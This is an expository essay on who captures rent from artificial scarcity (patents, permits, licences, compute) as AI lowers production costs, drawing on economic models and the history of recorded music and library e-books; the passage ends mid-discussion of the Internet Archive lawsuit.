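# Who controls artificial scarcity when AI makes most goods cheap

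## How a good can stay scarce when it is cheap to make

A good is artificially scarce when law, contract, ownership or choice limits its supply or access to it, even though suppliers could provide more for less than buyers would pay. One more copy of an e-book, for example, costs the publisher almost nothing, but a reader pays perhaps ten dollars for it because copyright law stops anyone else from selling the same text. Artificial intelligence (AI) has begun to lower the cost of producing text and software, and it may do the same for many other goods. How much of the saving reaches buyers depends largely on whether rival suppliers can enter the market and undercut one another. If a patent, a permit or a scarce site keeps them out, the price can stay well above cost, and whoever controls it can collect the difference.

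The idea is much older than AI. Mill, in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), observed that only a few commodities are naturally limited in supply, but that any commodity "may be artificially so". His example was the Dutch East India Company, which had a monopoly on the produce of the Spice Islands, in what is now Indonesia. In good seasons the company destroyed part of the crop. It evidently believed that selling the whole crop would lower the price so much that it would earn less than if it sold only part.

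### The basic terms

Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit of a good. For a baker, the marginal cost of a loaf is some flour, some fuel and a few minutes of work. The oven does not count, since the baker has already paid for it.

In economics, rent is income above what is needed to keep a resource or a firm in its present use. CORE Econ's *Technology and incentives*, a chapter of a free online textbook, explains it with an evening out. A concert is worth $55 to you and the ticket costs $25, so going leaves you $30 better off. Your next best option is babysitting, which pays $40 but takes $18 worth of effort, a gain of $22. Your rent from the concert is the difference, $8. Similarly, if a firm finds a cheaper production method and a patent keeps competitors from copying it, the firm's rent is its profit with the new method minus the profit it would have made with its competitors'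 method. Scarcity rent is rent earned because supply is limited, whether by nature or by a rule.

A non-rival good is one that a person can use without leaving less for others. A recipe is non-rival because a neighbour who copies it takes nothing from the cook, but the cake itself is rival. Sellers of non-rival goods usually need a legal or technical way to exclude people who have not paid. The most common is an exclusive right, which is a legal power to stop others from making, copying or selling something. For example, a novelist's copyright stops a print shop from selling photocopies of the novel. Plant (1934), in *The Economic Theory Concerning Patents for Inventions*, pointed out that people own land and tools because these are already scarce, whereas patents and copyrights "are the deliberate creation of statute law" and are meant to let the owner raise the price by restricting supply.

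A positional good is one that people value for where it places them relative to others, such as a front-row seat. Even if a theatre adds seats, it cannot put everyone in the front row.

In *World After Capital*, the venture capital investor Albert Wenger objects to defining scarcity by price because property rights could then make anything scarce. If one company owned the atmosphere and charged people for breathing, air would count as scarce. He would call a thing scarce only when there is less of it than people need to meet their basic needs, and by that definition digital information is already abundant. His definition is useful for judging whether a society can feed and house its members. It is less useful for working out who gets paid, since the owner of the air would collect the fee whether or not air counted as scarce.

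### Nature, rules and rank

Seafront plots are scarce because the coastline is limited. Mill put the best town sites, certain wines and old master paintings in the same group, because more of them can't be produced at any price. Their supply elasticity, which measures how much the quantity supplied grows when the price rises, is close to zero.

With a drug patent or a ban on buildings above three storeys, by contrast, suppliers know how to provide more and would do so at the current price, but a rule prevents them. A legislature could lift the rule without any advance in technology.

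Rank is scarce for a different reason. A race has only one first place, however many medals the organisers hand out, so neither cheap production nor a new law will make winning plentiful.

Most prices reflect both natural and artificial scarcity. A seafront flat may be expensive partly because the coast is short and partly because the planning code keeps the building low. Only the part of the price due to the code reflects artificial scarcity. Separating the two parts is hard in practice, and the same problem comes up again with land.

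### A worked example

Suppose a hundred people each want one unit of a good, and the most they would pay is spread evenly from 100 down to almost nothing. At a price P, the number who buy is Q = 100 − P. Each unit costs 20 to make, including an ordinary return on the maker's capital. AI then cuts that cost to 2.

If many firms can make the good, a firm that charges more than cost loses its customers to one that charges slightly less. So when the cost falls from 20 to 2, the price does too, 98 people buy instead of 80, and buyers receive the whole saving.

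Now give one firm a patent. It still cannot name any price it likes, because a higher price means fewer sales. Mill made this point with a story he took from the essayist Thomas De Quincey, about a trader on a remote steamboat who sells a musical box that cost six guineas for sixty. With two boxes to sell to the same passenger, Mill reckoned, the trader would have accepted seventy for the pair, since 70 minus 12 leaves more than 60 minus 6. The patent holder faces the same sort of trade-off. Its profit is the margin on each unit times the number of units, or (P − c)(100 − P), where c is the unit cost. The two factors always add up to 100 − c, and a product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. So the firm sets P − c = 100 − P, which gives P = (100 + c)/2. With a cost of 20 the price is 60, the firm sells 40 units and its profit is 40 × 40 = 1,600. With a cost of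 2 the price is 51, sales are 49 and profit is 49 × 49 = 2,401. Cost has fallen by 18 and the price by only 9. (That the firm passes on exactly half is a feature of straight-line demand. With demand curves of other shapes it would pass on more or less.)

In the last version, many firms again make the good, but a rule caps total sales at 40 units. The price is 60, the level at which there are exactly 40 buyers. Cost does not affect this price, so it stays at 60 when cost falls from 20 to 2. Rent on each unit rises from 40 to 58, and total rent rises from 1,600 to 2,320.

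| Market | Unit cost | Price | Units sold | Total rent | Buyers' gain | Deadweight loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 20 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 3,200 | 0 |
| Competition | 2 | 2 | 98 | 0 | 4,802 | 0 |
| Single seller | 20 | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 800 | 800 |
| Single seller | 2 | 51 | 49 | 2,401 | 1,200.5 | 1,200.5 |
| Supply capped at 40 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 800 | 800 |
| Supply capped at 40 | 2 | 60 | 40 | 2,320 | 800 | 1,682 |

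The buyers' gain is the difference between the most each buyer would have paid and what they did pay, added up over all buyers. Under the cap, a tenfold fall in cost does not change this gain. A single seller would lower the price somewhat, because selling more units becomes profitable when each one costs less to make. The firms under the cap would, as a group, also prefer to sell 49 units rather than 40, since their total profit would be 2,401 instead of 2,320, but they would not want sales to reach 98.

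The last column shows the deadweight loss, which is the value that nobody receives because a worthwhile sale does not happen. Suppose a person would pay 30 for a good that costs 2 to make. The single seller charges 51, so she goes without, and 28 of possible benefit is lost. At a unit cost of 2, 49 people value the good at more than its cost but less than its price. Their average loss is 24.5, for a total of 1,200.5. Under the cap, 58 people go without, with an average loss of 29 and a total of 1,682. CORE Econ's *The firm and its customers* attributes this kind of loss to prices above marginal cost in general. In this example, the loss also grows as production gets cheaper. When the good cost 20 to make, refusing the person who would pay 30 wasted only 10.

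Such a limit may not always do harm, because the example leaves out the cost of inventing the good. If inventing it cost 1,000, competition would leave nothing to repay the inventor, since the price would equal the unit cost, and perhaps nobody would invent it. With a patent and a unit cost of 20, the inventor recovers the 1,000 and keeps another 600, and buyers gain 800. Both are better off than they would be without the good, despite the deadweight loss. This argument depends on the patent having brought about the invention. Plant doubted how far that holds, since some inventors cannot help inventing and some inventions are accidents. In those cases the public pays the higher price for something it would have had anyway. Cheaper production also increases what the inventor earns beyond the cost of invention. At a unit cost of 2, the same patent brings in 2,401, so the inventor keeps 1,401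 instead of 600 after recovering the 1,000.

### How holders keep a limit in place

The means vary a good deal in how long they last and in how easily a rival can get round them.

- Exclusive rights. In the United States a patent lasts 20 years and a copyright ordinarily lasts for the author's life plus 70, according to OpenStax's *How Monopolies Form*, a chapter of another free textbook. Owners can renew a trademark for as long as they use it. Trade secrets need no registration: Coca-Cola has no patent on its formula and simply does not publish it.
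- Permits. US law lets only the Postal Service deliver first-class mail. From the 1930s to the 1970s federal rules also limited where airlines could fly and what they could charge.
- Ownership of an input. In the 1930s the Aluminum Company of America controlled most of the supply of bauxite, the ore of aluminium, and other firms could not make enough metal to compete. An input, right or permission that others cannot do without and that few parties control is a chokepoint.
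- Contracts and technical locks. A publisher's licence may forbid a library to lend an e-book more than a set number of times, and encryption may stop the file from opening on another company's device.
- Rank. A printmaker who numbers an edition and destroys the plate limits supply by choice, and collectors pay more because other collectors have to go without.

Scale can also keep rivals out, without any rule. Once a water company has laid its pipes, serving one more house costs it little, while a second company would have to pay for a second network. This barrier weakens where AI makes a product cheap to build from scratch, as with some software, but a patent on the product remains as strong as before.

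These controls are worth little if buyers have a good substitute. Plant noted that most owners of ordinary property cannot change the market price, because too many other people own the same thing or something similar. The same is true of many copyright owners. Someone who writes a little-known thriller, for example, has a legal monopoly on that book but hardly any power over what readers pay for thrillers.

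Three questions therefore apply to every case of artificial scarcity:

1. Who sets the limit?
2. Who receives the gap between price and cost?
3. What has ended the gap, where anything has?

The people who set a limit are often not the ones who collect the rent from it. A city council may cap the number of permits, for example, while the permit holders collect the rent. If owners can sell their permits, the price will come to include the rent that buyers expect to earn, a process economists call capitalisation. Someone who buys at that price earns only an ordinary return, because the gain went to the seller. The body that sets a limit may also end it. Mill mentions that tea was under a monopoly in Britain until 1834, when Parliament took away the privilege it had granted to the English East India Company.

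### How cheap goods have become so far

The premise that AI will make most goods cheap has not yet been shown to hold generally, and most of the evidence for it comes from goods that consist of text or code.

The evidence on what AI can build in software is strong, but the evidence on what has happened in the market is weaker. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports that leading coding agents can complete increasingly long benchmark tasks. Measured in human working hours, the task length at which they succeed 50% of the time has doubled about every 129 days since 2023. In a survey the paper cites, 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the function itself with such agents. Yet purchased software's share of US investment rose over the same period. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) gives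 a reason for caution about the savings: as code gets cheaper to generate, people generate more of it, and somebody has to review, integrate and maintain it all.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance on tests falls by a factor of five to ten each year, although the best results have often required costlier models. In publishing, the economists Reimers and Waldfogel argue that language models reduce the cost of producing a book and so bring more titles to market. The number of new e-books on Amazon rose from about 120,000 a month in late 2022 to about 300,000 a month by late 2025, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of their work, *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*.

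Across the US economy as a whole, however, output per hour in nonfarm businesses was only 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026). Output per hour is only a rough guide to marginal cost, but at 2.1% a year, a tenfold gain like the one in the worked example would take about 110 years. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports from the bureau's figures that growth within the quarter was faster, at an annual rate of 3.6%. Manufacturing productivity, however, grew at a rate of only 0.3%, and manufacturers' labour cost per unit rose at a rate of 2.7%.

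## Where the money goes when production gets cheaper

If AI makes many goods much cheaper, people will be able to buy what they buy now and have money left over. They may spend that money on whatever stays scarce, such as land, and push up its price. This is often claimed to be inevitable, but people may instead respond to low prices by buying far more of the cheap goods, which could leave them with less to spend on other things than before.

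### When cheap goods make scarce ones dearer

Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, uses a small model economy to work out which of these will happen. The model has three goods: an automated good, which competing firms sell at cost; a good in fixed supply, such as land; and a third good that stands for everything else. Firms use up some of the third good to make the automated one, and people consume the rest. Some people own the fixed good and collect rent from those who use it.

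After buying as much of the automated good as they want, people split their remaining money between the fixed good and everything else in a constant ratio, β to γ. These are the weights they put on the two. The economy starts with total resources of M, and making X units of the automated good at a cost of q each uses up qX. That leaves M − qX for people to consume directly, and their spending on the fixed good is β/γ times that amount:

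Total scarcity rent = (β/γ)(M − qX)

In an example with M = 100, β = γ and 10 units of the fixed good, the automated good at first costs 1 per unit and people buy 40 units. That leaves 60, and because β = γ, they also spend 60 on the fixed good, so its price is 6. They can spend 160 in total with resources of only 100 because the 60 they pay in rent is also the owners' income. Then productivity rises tenfold and the automated good's cost falls to 0.1 per unit.

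| Demand for the automated good | Unit cost | Units bought | Spending on it | Total rent | Price of the fixed good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gain | 1 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 6 |
| Grows 2.5 times | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 9 |
| Grows 10 times | 0.1 | 400 | 40 | 60 | 6 |
| Grows 15 times | 0.1 | 600 | 60 | 40 | 4 |

The unit cost is the same in the last three rows, yet the price of the fixed good rises by half in one and falls by a third in another. So the common claim does not hold in general, though it may well hold for particular goods. For an economy in which everyone is alike, Song derives a test based on how quickly extra units lose value to the buyer. If consuming 1% more of the automated good lowers the value of one more unit by more than 1%, spending on the good falls as it gets cheaper, and the rent on the fixed good rises. If the value drops by less than 1%, the rent falls.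 Bread probably belongs to the first group, since few people want ten times as much of it at any price, while computing may belong to the second.

The model also includes ownership. Suppose that half the people, the landlords, own all ten units of the fixed good, and the other half are tenants who are otherwise identical to them. Before the productivity gain, the tenants spend 15 on the fixed good and get 2.5 units. If spending on the automated good then falls to 10, they pay 22.5 for the same 2.5 units. They are still better off, because they get more of everything except the fixed good.

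Spreading land ownership more evenly would usually reduce inequality, but it can also increase it. Song simulated 200 people and measured inequality in their use of the fixed good with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). Equalising land cut the coefficient from 0.235 to 0.117 when the people with the most land also had the most of everything else. It raised the coefficient from 0 to 0.117 when the people with the most land had the least of everything else, because the two inequalities had previously cancelled out.

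### A fixed stock of chips and a full data centre

Song shows that whether owners of a limited stock of compute collect rent for as long as the stock stays limited depends on what limits output. Compute here means the chips, memory and data centres that train and run AI models.

In one version of the model, firms combine a fixed stock of compute with other inputs, and 35% of what buyers spend on the automated good goes to the owners of the compute. Buyers want only 100 units of the good. As technology improves, the total cost of making those 100 units falls towards zero, and the owners' rent falls with it, even though their share and the stock of compute stay the same. In the simulation, the rent drops from 64.28 to less than 0.00001.

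In the other version, compute limits how much the economy can produce, and buyers want more than that. The price rises until demand matches what can be produced, and the owners of the compute keep the difference between price and cost. Their rent grows from 445.50 to 606.53. This works like the capped market in the worked example, where cheaper production left the price unchanged. Counting the world's chips is therefore not enough to tell whether their owners will earn rent. That depends on whether buyers would want more than the chips can supply at a price equal to cost.

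Song chose all these numbers to illustrate the equations and did not estimate them from any real economy. The paper discloses extensive use of AI tools for the algebra, simulation code and drafting, and says the human authors still have to check the proofs by hand. That matters little for the rent equation, which follows from a few lines of algebra. The model's omissions matter more. The supply of the fixed good cannot grow, whereas high rents in a real city may lead to more building. Nobody in the model buys anything for status. There are also no patents or market power, so the automated good always sells at cost.

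A patent could change the result a good deal. In the worked example, when the single seller's cost fell from 20 to 2, buyers' total spending on the good rose from 2,400 to 2,499, so they had no extra money to bid up the price of land. The seller's profit rose by about 800, and the effect on land prices would depend on how its shareholders spent that money.

### What richer buyers want

In Song's model, people split their remaining money in the same ratio however rich they become, but real buyers may not. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas argues that as machines make ordinary goods cheap, people will spend a growing share of their income on exclusive things and on goods and services in which a person is part of what they are paying for, such as teaching, nursing, live performance and hospitality. He calls this the relational sector. His opening example is Starbucks, which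 spent years automating its coffee-making and cutting staff, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store.

Farming is the usual precedent. It employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. People eat at least as much as they did then, but they spend a smaller share of their income on food. Such a shift can come from a price effect, in which people respond to a change in relative prices, or from an income effect, in which people want a different mix of goods as they get richer, even if prices stay the same.

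Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2015), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, fitted a model of demand to postwar data from 39 countries to estimate how much of the movement of jobs between agriculture, manufacturing and services came from income effects and how much from price effects. In the 2019 revision, which Imas relies on, income effects account for over 75% of that movement in the model.

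The figure depends on the version. In a later draft, Comin and colleagues (2020) put it at over 73%, because relative prices accounted for only 2% of the shift between agriculture and manufacturing but 27% of the shift between manufacturing and services. The abstract of the published article (Comin and colleagues 2021), as posted on Lashkari's web page, gives over 80%. In the 2020 draft, they also estimated that in an average country a 10% rise in total spending raises spending on agricultural goods by 5.6% and on services by 11.4%. An earlier study of the United States by the economist Timo Boppart found the two effects roughly equal. Comin and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to his assumptions about how demand responds to prices.

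This is good evidence that richer people buy a different mix of things, but much weaker evidence that they will buy human-made or exclusive things, since the data have only three sectors and "services" covers phone contracts as well as nursing. Imas cites a 2022 survey of American households to support the second claim. The richest fifth spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the ratio was much larger for dining out, entertainment and education. He also cites his own experiments, in which people paid more for things that others could not have.

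Whether the money people save on cheaper goods goes to artificial scarcity depends on what they buy instead. A nurse's time is scarce because she can work only so many hours in a day, and she earns a wage for it. A fashion house that makes 200 copies of a bag when it could make 20,000 earns scarcity rent from a limit it chose.

The economist Philip Trammell doubts that either kind of good will absorb most spending in the long run. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000, who might have reasoned that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their income on songs. They didn't, because people kept inventing other things to buy. Arts, entertainment and recreation together now make up 1.1% of US output. Imas can point to what the rich buy today, but the rich are choosing among today's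 products, and AI could invent many new ones.

Trammell includes goods protected by patent, copyright or trade secret among those that might take a growing share of spending. But he also thinks a high price for anything scarce encourages others to find a substitute. The Coca-Cola Company alone decides how much of its original drink to sell, but the drink's share of US soda sales has fallen from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today because rivals have introduced so many others. This example works well for brands, but it may not apply to a chokepoint such as an operating permit, because a rival with a better service would need the same permit.

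### Concentration without artificial scarcity

Even an economy with no patents, permits or scarce sites could become extremely unequal. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands gets little use from a third hammer, so as owners accumulate capital, each extra piece earns less, while workers become the scarce input and earn more. This has limited the inequality that capital accumulation causes.

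With full automation, robots could do all the work, including building and running more robots. The supply of workers would no longer limit the use of capital, so the return on capital need not fall as it accumulates. Nearly all income would then go to the owners of capital, and the distribution of income would come to resemble the distribution of wealth.

Wealth is already distributed very unevenly. According to Trammell and Patel, the US Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. It is probably over 0.9 for publicly traded shares, which they expect to gain more from automation than houses will. The richest 1% of households own 54% of these shares, and the poorest half own 1%. For comparison, the highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. If the rich also continue to save more and earn higher returns, the gap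 will keep widening.

Owners can collect income and grow richer than others without artificial scarcity. Suppose a robot costs 100 to build and no patent or permit stops anyone from building one. Competition holds the yearly charge for hiring a robot to 15, of which 10 pays for wear and replacement and 5 is an ordinary return on the money invested. The price equals the cost, including that return, but someone who owns a thousand robots still receives 5,000 a year, while someone who owns none receives nothing. If two families start with equal fortunes, and one reinvests its whole return while the other reinvests half, the first will be about eleven times as rich as the second after a hundred years.

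A chokepoint such as a patent can make its holder rich even if the holder rents all its machines from others. That income stops when the patent expires or a rival finds a way around it, whereas income from owning a thousand ordinary robots has no such expiry date.

In practice the two can overlap. Trammell and Patel say the rich earn higher returns partly because they can invest in private companies that small investors cannot reach. Such companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% today. The usual explanation is that more of a firm's value now lies in assets such as proprietary technology, which outsiders find hard to judge. Exclusive rights and trade secrets protect some of that technology. Natural scarcity plays a smaller part. Natural resources, excluding urban land, earn only about 5% of world income, and Trammell and Patel expect that share to stay low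 for a long time.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income may rise, but not that it will approach 100%. For that to happen, capital would have to keep growing without limit, unless machines became perfect substitutes for people in every task. Savers will add capital only while the return covers its loss of value and compensates them for waiting to spend. Rapid progress raises the return they need because it makes last year's machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3% on top, each new machine must earn 33% a year, however many machines already exist. If the return drops below that, whether from a shortage of land or something else, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 70% or 80%.

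Trammell and Patel expect interest rates many times higher than 5% under full automation, so the return might meet Albrecht's threshold. The dispute depends largely on what capital would earn once it was thousands of times more plentiful than now, and neither side has an estimate of that. The answer may not matter very much for inequality. If capital's share of income stopped at 70% and all capital were distributed as stocks are now, the richest tenth would still receive 65% of all income from capital alone.

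Albrecht also objects to the progressive tax on capital that Trammell and Patel recommend. If savers insist on a given return after tax, they will build fewer machines until the return before tax rises enough to offset the tax. Any remaining workers will then have less equipment and earn lower wages. A worldwide tax would stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but it could not make them save.

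In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but that several of those premises are unstated and doubtful. Trammell and Patel assume that humans keep control of the AI systems, that the systems do not come to own most of the capital, and that courts go on enforcing property claims of any size. He also considers Albrecht's calculations irrelevant, because they concern how easily capital can replace labour in a world where it already has. The same doubts apply to artificial scarcity, perhaps more strongly, because a patent or permit is worthless unless a government enforces it.

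Mowshowitz also questions whether inequality would be the main problem. He argues that a very small tax could keep everyone comfortable in a world that rich, and he would not mind if other people owned galaxies. But he takes seriously the fear that great wealth turns into political power.

### When compute limits growth

Trammell and Patel treat capital as something owners can multiply more or less freely. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, examines an economy in which AI can do every kind of valuable work but compute, though growing, is finite at any moment. Restrepo is a Yale economist and a member of the AI company Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

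He calls work "bottleneck" if the economy needs more of it to keep growing, as with producing energy or advancing science. The rest is "supplementary", and he suggests hospitality and the arts as examples. AI eventually takes part in all the bottleneck work, because otherwise a fixed number of people would hold back the rest of the economy. From then on, output grows at the same rate as compute.

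People can still earn wages, but the cost of doing the same work with compute limits how much. Suppose one unit of compute adds $5,000 a year to output, and a bookkeeper's job takes 10 units. No employer will pay a bookkeeper more than $50,000 a year, because compute can do the same work for that amount. A hundred bookkeepers do the work of 1,000 units of compute. If the economy also has 1,000 units of compute, the bookkeepers receive half of all income. If it has 99,000 units, they receive 1%, even though their wages haven't fallen.

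How far off this is depends on how much compute the world has. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers performed about 10²¹ operations per second in early 2023, and that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. By those figures, the computers matched between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Their capacity would have to grow by a factor of 80,000 to 8 million before it exceeded that of eight billion brains, though he also cites a long-run estimate of 10⁵⁴ operations per second.

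Before that point, some workers may earn scarcity rent too. If compute is plentiful but programmers have not yet worked out how to automate a skill, people with that skill can charge a premium, which they lose abruptly once AI can do the last of their tasks. If compute is the constraint, automation spreads gradually and wages adjust without sudden drops.

Restrepo also shows that workers as a group should earn at least as much as they did before AI, because otherwise some of them could go back to producing things in the old way. This holds only if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If production also needs land, people working in the old way would have to outbid the AI economy for it, and workers could end up earning less than before.

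In this economy compute keeps its value as it grows, whereas in Song's first version its rent vanished. This is because Restrepo's economy always has a use for more output, while Song's buyers wanted only 100 units of the automated good. But Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, so his model cannot show how much of compute's income is scarcity rent. If any firm can buy chips and build data centres, the owners of compute, like the robot owners above, earn about what they would on any other investment. If a few suppliers can limit how fast others build, those suppliers, or the firms that already have capacity, can earn more.

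## Recorded music and e-books after copying became free

In June 1999 Shawn Fanning, an American student, released Napster, a program that let people copy song files from one another's computers over the internet. A new CD cost about $15 in a US shop, while people could download the same songs through Napster for free. The marginal cost of a copy had fallen almost to zero, and record companies have been finding ways to charge for music ever since.

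### From Napster to subscriptions

The record companies sued Napster in December 1999, and court orders led it to shut down in July 2001. By then other programmers had written similar software, some of which had no central computer that a court could shut down. From 2003 the US labels sued tens of thousands of people for sharing files. They also tried copy protection, with little success. In 2005 Sony BMG had to recall millions of CDs because copy-protection software hidden on them left buyers' computers open to attack.

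Meanwhile, legal music became cheaper and easier to get. Apple's iTunes Store opened in 2003 and sold single songs for 99 cents. By 2009, Apple had removed the locks that tied the files to approved devices. Spotify launched in Europe in 2008 and let subscribers play almost any song for about $10 a month.

Lemley and Desai (2023), in *Scarcity, regulation, and the abundance society*, think the record labels should have learned earlier from home video. Film studios at first charged $80 to $90 for a video cassette, so mostly rental shops bought them. A few studios then tried $19.95. By 1996, sales to households had reached $7.2 billion, on top of a rental market of $9.2 billion.

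Illegal copies limit a seller's price much as a rival product would. In the worked example, a single seller with a unit cost of 2 charged 51 and made a profit of 2,401. Suppose buyers can also get an illegal copy, but the time, risk and poorer quality deter them as much as a price of 10 would. The seller can then charge only about 10, so it sells 90 units and its profit falls to 720. Buyers' gain more than triples, from about 1,200 to 4,050.

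Revenue from recorded music fell for most of the next 15 years and then recovered. The latest figure comes from the *Global Music Report 2026* (2026) by IFPI, the record companies' international trade body. The earlier figures are approximate, partly because IFPI restates past years when exchange rates change. The last column adjusts for US consumer prices.

| Year | Global revenue at the time | In 2025 dollars |
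|---|---|---|
| 1999 (peak) | about $22 billion | about $43 billion |
| 2014 (trough) | about $13 billion | about $18 billion |
| 2025 | $31.7 billion | $31.7 billion |

After eleven years of growth, the recorded music industry still earns roughly a quarter less than at its peak. Paid subscriptions now bring in 52.4% of its revenue.

### Where ten dollars goes

In a 2022 study of music streaming, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that services kept about 30% of their revenue. About 55% went to the owners of the recordings, usually labels, and 15% to songwriters and their publishers. Labels then pay performers out of their part. According to IFPI, performers received 35.5% of the three largest labels' revenue in 2024, up from 31.0% in 2016. Together these figures give a rough division of a $10 subscription:

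| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| Streaming service | $3.00 |
| Label, after paying performers | $3.55 |
| Performers | $1.95 |
| Songwriters and their publishers | $1.50 |

The performers' amount may be too high, because IFPI's percentage comes from the labels themselves and covers all their revenue from music they own or license, not just streaming. The British authority put the average royalty rate in major labels' deals at about 23% in 2021. At that rate, performers would get $1.30.

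The label's $3.55 is also only partly rent. In 2024, labels spent $8.1 billion, about 27% of the industry's revenue, on marketing and on finding and developing artists. The British authority concluded that neither labels nor streaming services were likely to be making large excess profits. This suggests that competition for artists and subscribers uses up much of the income from copyright.

NPR's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026) explains that a streaming service pools its subscription revenue and divides part of it according to each song's share of all plays. A subscriber's money therefore doesn't go specifically to the musicians she plays. Suppose a service has two subscribers, each of whom contributes $7 to the part that is divided. One plays a folk singer 10 times and the other plays a pop star 990 times. The folk singer and everyone else with rights in her songs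 split 1% of $14, or 14 cents.

### Did the music get worse?

If labels and musicians earn less from a song, they may make fewer or worse songs. Joel Waldfogel, one of the two economists who produced the earlier figures on new e-books, looked for such a decline after Napster.

In *Copyright Protection, Technological Change, and the Quality of New Products*, Waldfogel (2012) built three indices to measure quality. The first uses critics' retrospective lists, such as *Rolling Stone*'s 500 best albums of all time. He explains in Digitopoly's *Is the Sky Falling?* (2011) that every album on such a list has met the same standard, whatever year it came out, so the number of listed albums from each year shows how much good music that year produced.

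The other two indices use sales and airplay. People buy and play old songs less than new ones, so Waldfogel adjusted for the usual decline with age. If songs from 2003 later got more airplay than songs of their age normally do, he rated that year's music higher. He found no fall in quality after 1999 on any of the three indices, and the sales and airplay indices both suggested a rise.

In a separate study, Waldfogel counted the acclaimed works released each year since 1960. He compared the number released after Napster with the earlier level and trend, and with the number of new single songs after iTunes revived that format. He found no sign of a drop in the number of new recordings or new artists. He attributes this to the lower cost of recording and releasing music, and to independent labels releasing more of it.

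The results are hard to interpret because file sharing cut revenue at about the same time as home-recording software cut costs. Waldfogel's studies show that the two changes together did no visible harm to supply, but they cannot measure how much more good music there would have been if costs had fallen and copyright had stayed as strong as before. Copyright also did not disappear, since labels were still collecting about $13 billion a year when revenue was at its lowest.

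### Lemley's case for weaker rights

The Stanford law professor Mark Lemley thinks this experience undermines the usual case for intellectual property (IP), exclusive rights such as patents and copyrights. In *IP in a World Without Scarcity* (2015), he points out that efforts to lock down the internet failed, yet people created more than ever.

Lemley starts from the premise that copyright, like a patent, benefits the public only if the work would not otherwise exist. As creation and distribution get cheaper, creators need less reward to cover their costs, and people who create mainly for enjoyment can reach an audience without a publisher. In a blog summary of the article, he compares IP to the rules that once kept new competitors out of airlines, trucking and telephones. Many of these services improved once the rules had gone, although regulators had often thought the industries could not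 survive without them.

In the worked example, if AI also cut the cost of invention from 1,000 to 100, the inventor would earn 2,401 from the patent, 24 times that cost, so a much weaker patent would still cover it.

Waldfogel's results support Lemley on music, but some works are still expensive to make. A singer can now record an album in a bedroom, while a film with a large cast may still cost $100 million, which its backers need some way to earn back. The recovery in music revenue also depended on copyright more than Lemley and Desai suggest when they credit it to new business practices and live performance rather than the law. Spotify pays the labels because it needs their permission, and a service that could legally stream every song without permission would have had little reason to pay them.

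Another reply to Lemley is that musicians became poorer. The industry's revenue fell by more than half in real terms between 1999 and 2014. Performers' share has since grown, but many more of them now compete for it. The British authority found that the top 0.4% of artists accounted for over 60% of streams. Concerts have made up for some of the loss, though mostly for musicians who can fill a hall.

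This matters by Lemley's standard only if it reduces what the public gets to hear, and so far there is little sign that it has. People who think musicians are entitled to a living from their recordings will not accept that standard, because they consider it unfair for musicians to be badly paid even if the public still gets a steady supply of good songs.

### One reader at a time

Library e-books are a clearer case of artificial scarcity. A single file could serve every reader in a city at once, but the publisher's licence usually allows only one reader at a time for each copy the library pays for.

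US copyright law lets a library lend a printed book it has bought for as long as the book lasts. This rule does not cover e-books, because sending a file to a reader makes a new copy. Libraries need a licence to lend them, and publishers set the terms. Since 2011, HarperCollins's standard licence has expired after 26 loans, and several other large publishers have used licences that expire after two years. Around 2019, a popular new e-book that cost a consumer about $15 could cost a library $55 to $65 for two years.

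Suppose a library pays $60 for such a licence and lends the book for three weeks at a time. It can make at most 34 loans before the licence expires, at about $1.76 each. If a hundred people want the book, the last of them will wait more than five and a half years, and the library will have to buy the licence three times. The library could shorten the queue by buying more licences at $60 each, although sending another file costs almost nothing.

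Publishers reply that free e-books from a library would replace too many sales. Borrowing a printed book takes two trips to the library, and the copy wears out, whereas readers can borrow an e-book at home and it never wears out. Part of the licence fee also goes to authors. These are reasonable grounds for charging libraries more than consumers, since many people will read the same copy, but they don't show that the present price or the waiting list is needed to keep authors writing.

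Libraries have occasionally forced a publisher to change its terms. In November 2019 Macmillan began limiting each library system to one copy of each new e-book for the first eight weeks after release. Some libraries stopped buying Macmillan's e-books in protest, and the company dropped the limit in March 2020.

The Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, tried to avoid the licences. It scanned printed books and lent the scans to one reader at a time for each printed copy that it or a partner library held. When the pandemic closed libraries in March 2020, it lifted that limit for about 12 weeks. Four publishers sued over 127 books. The Archive relied on fair use, a US doctrine that allows some copying without permission.

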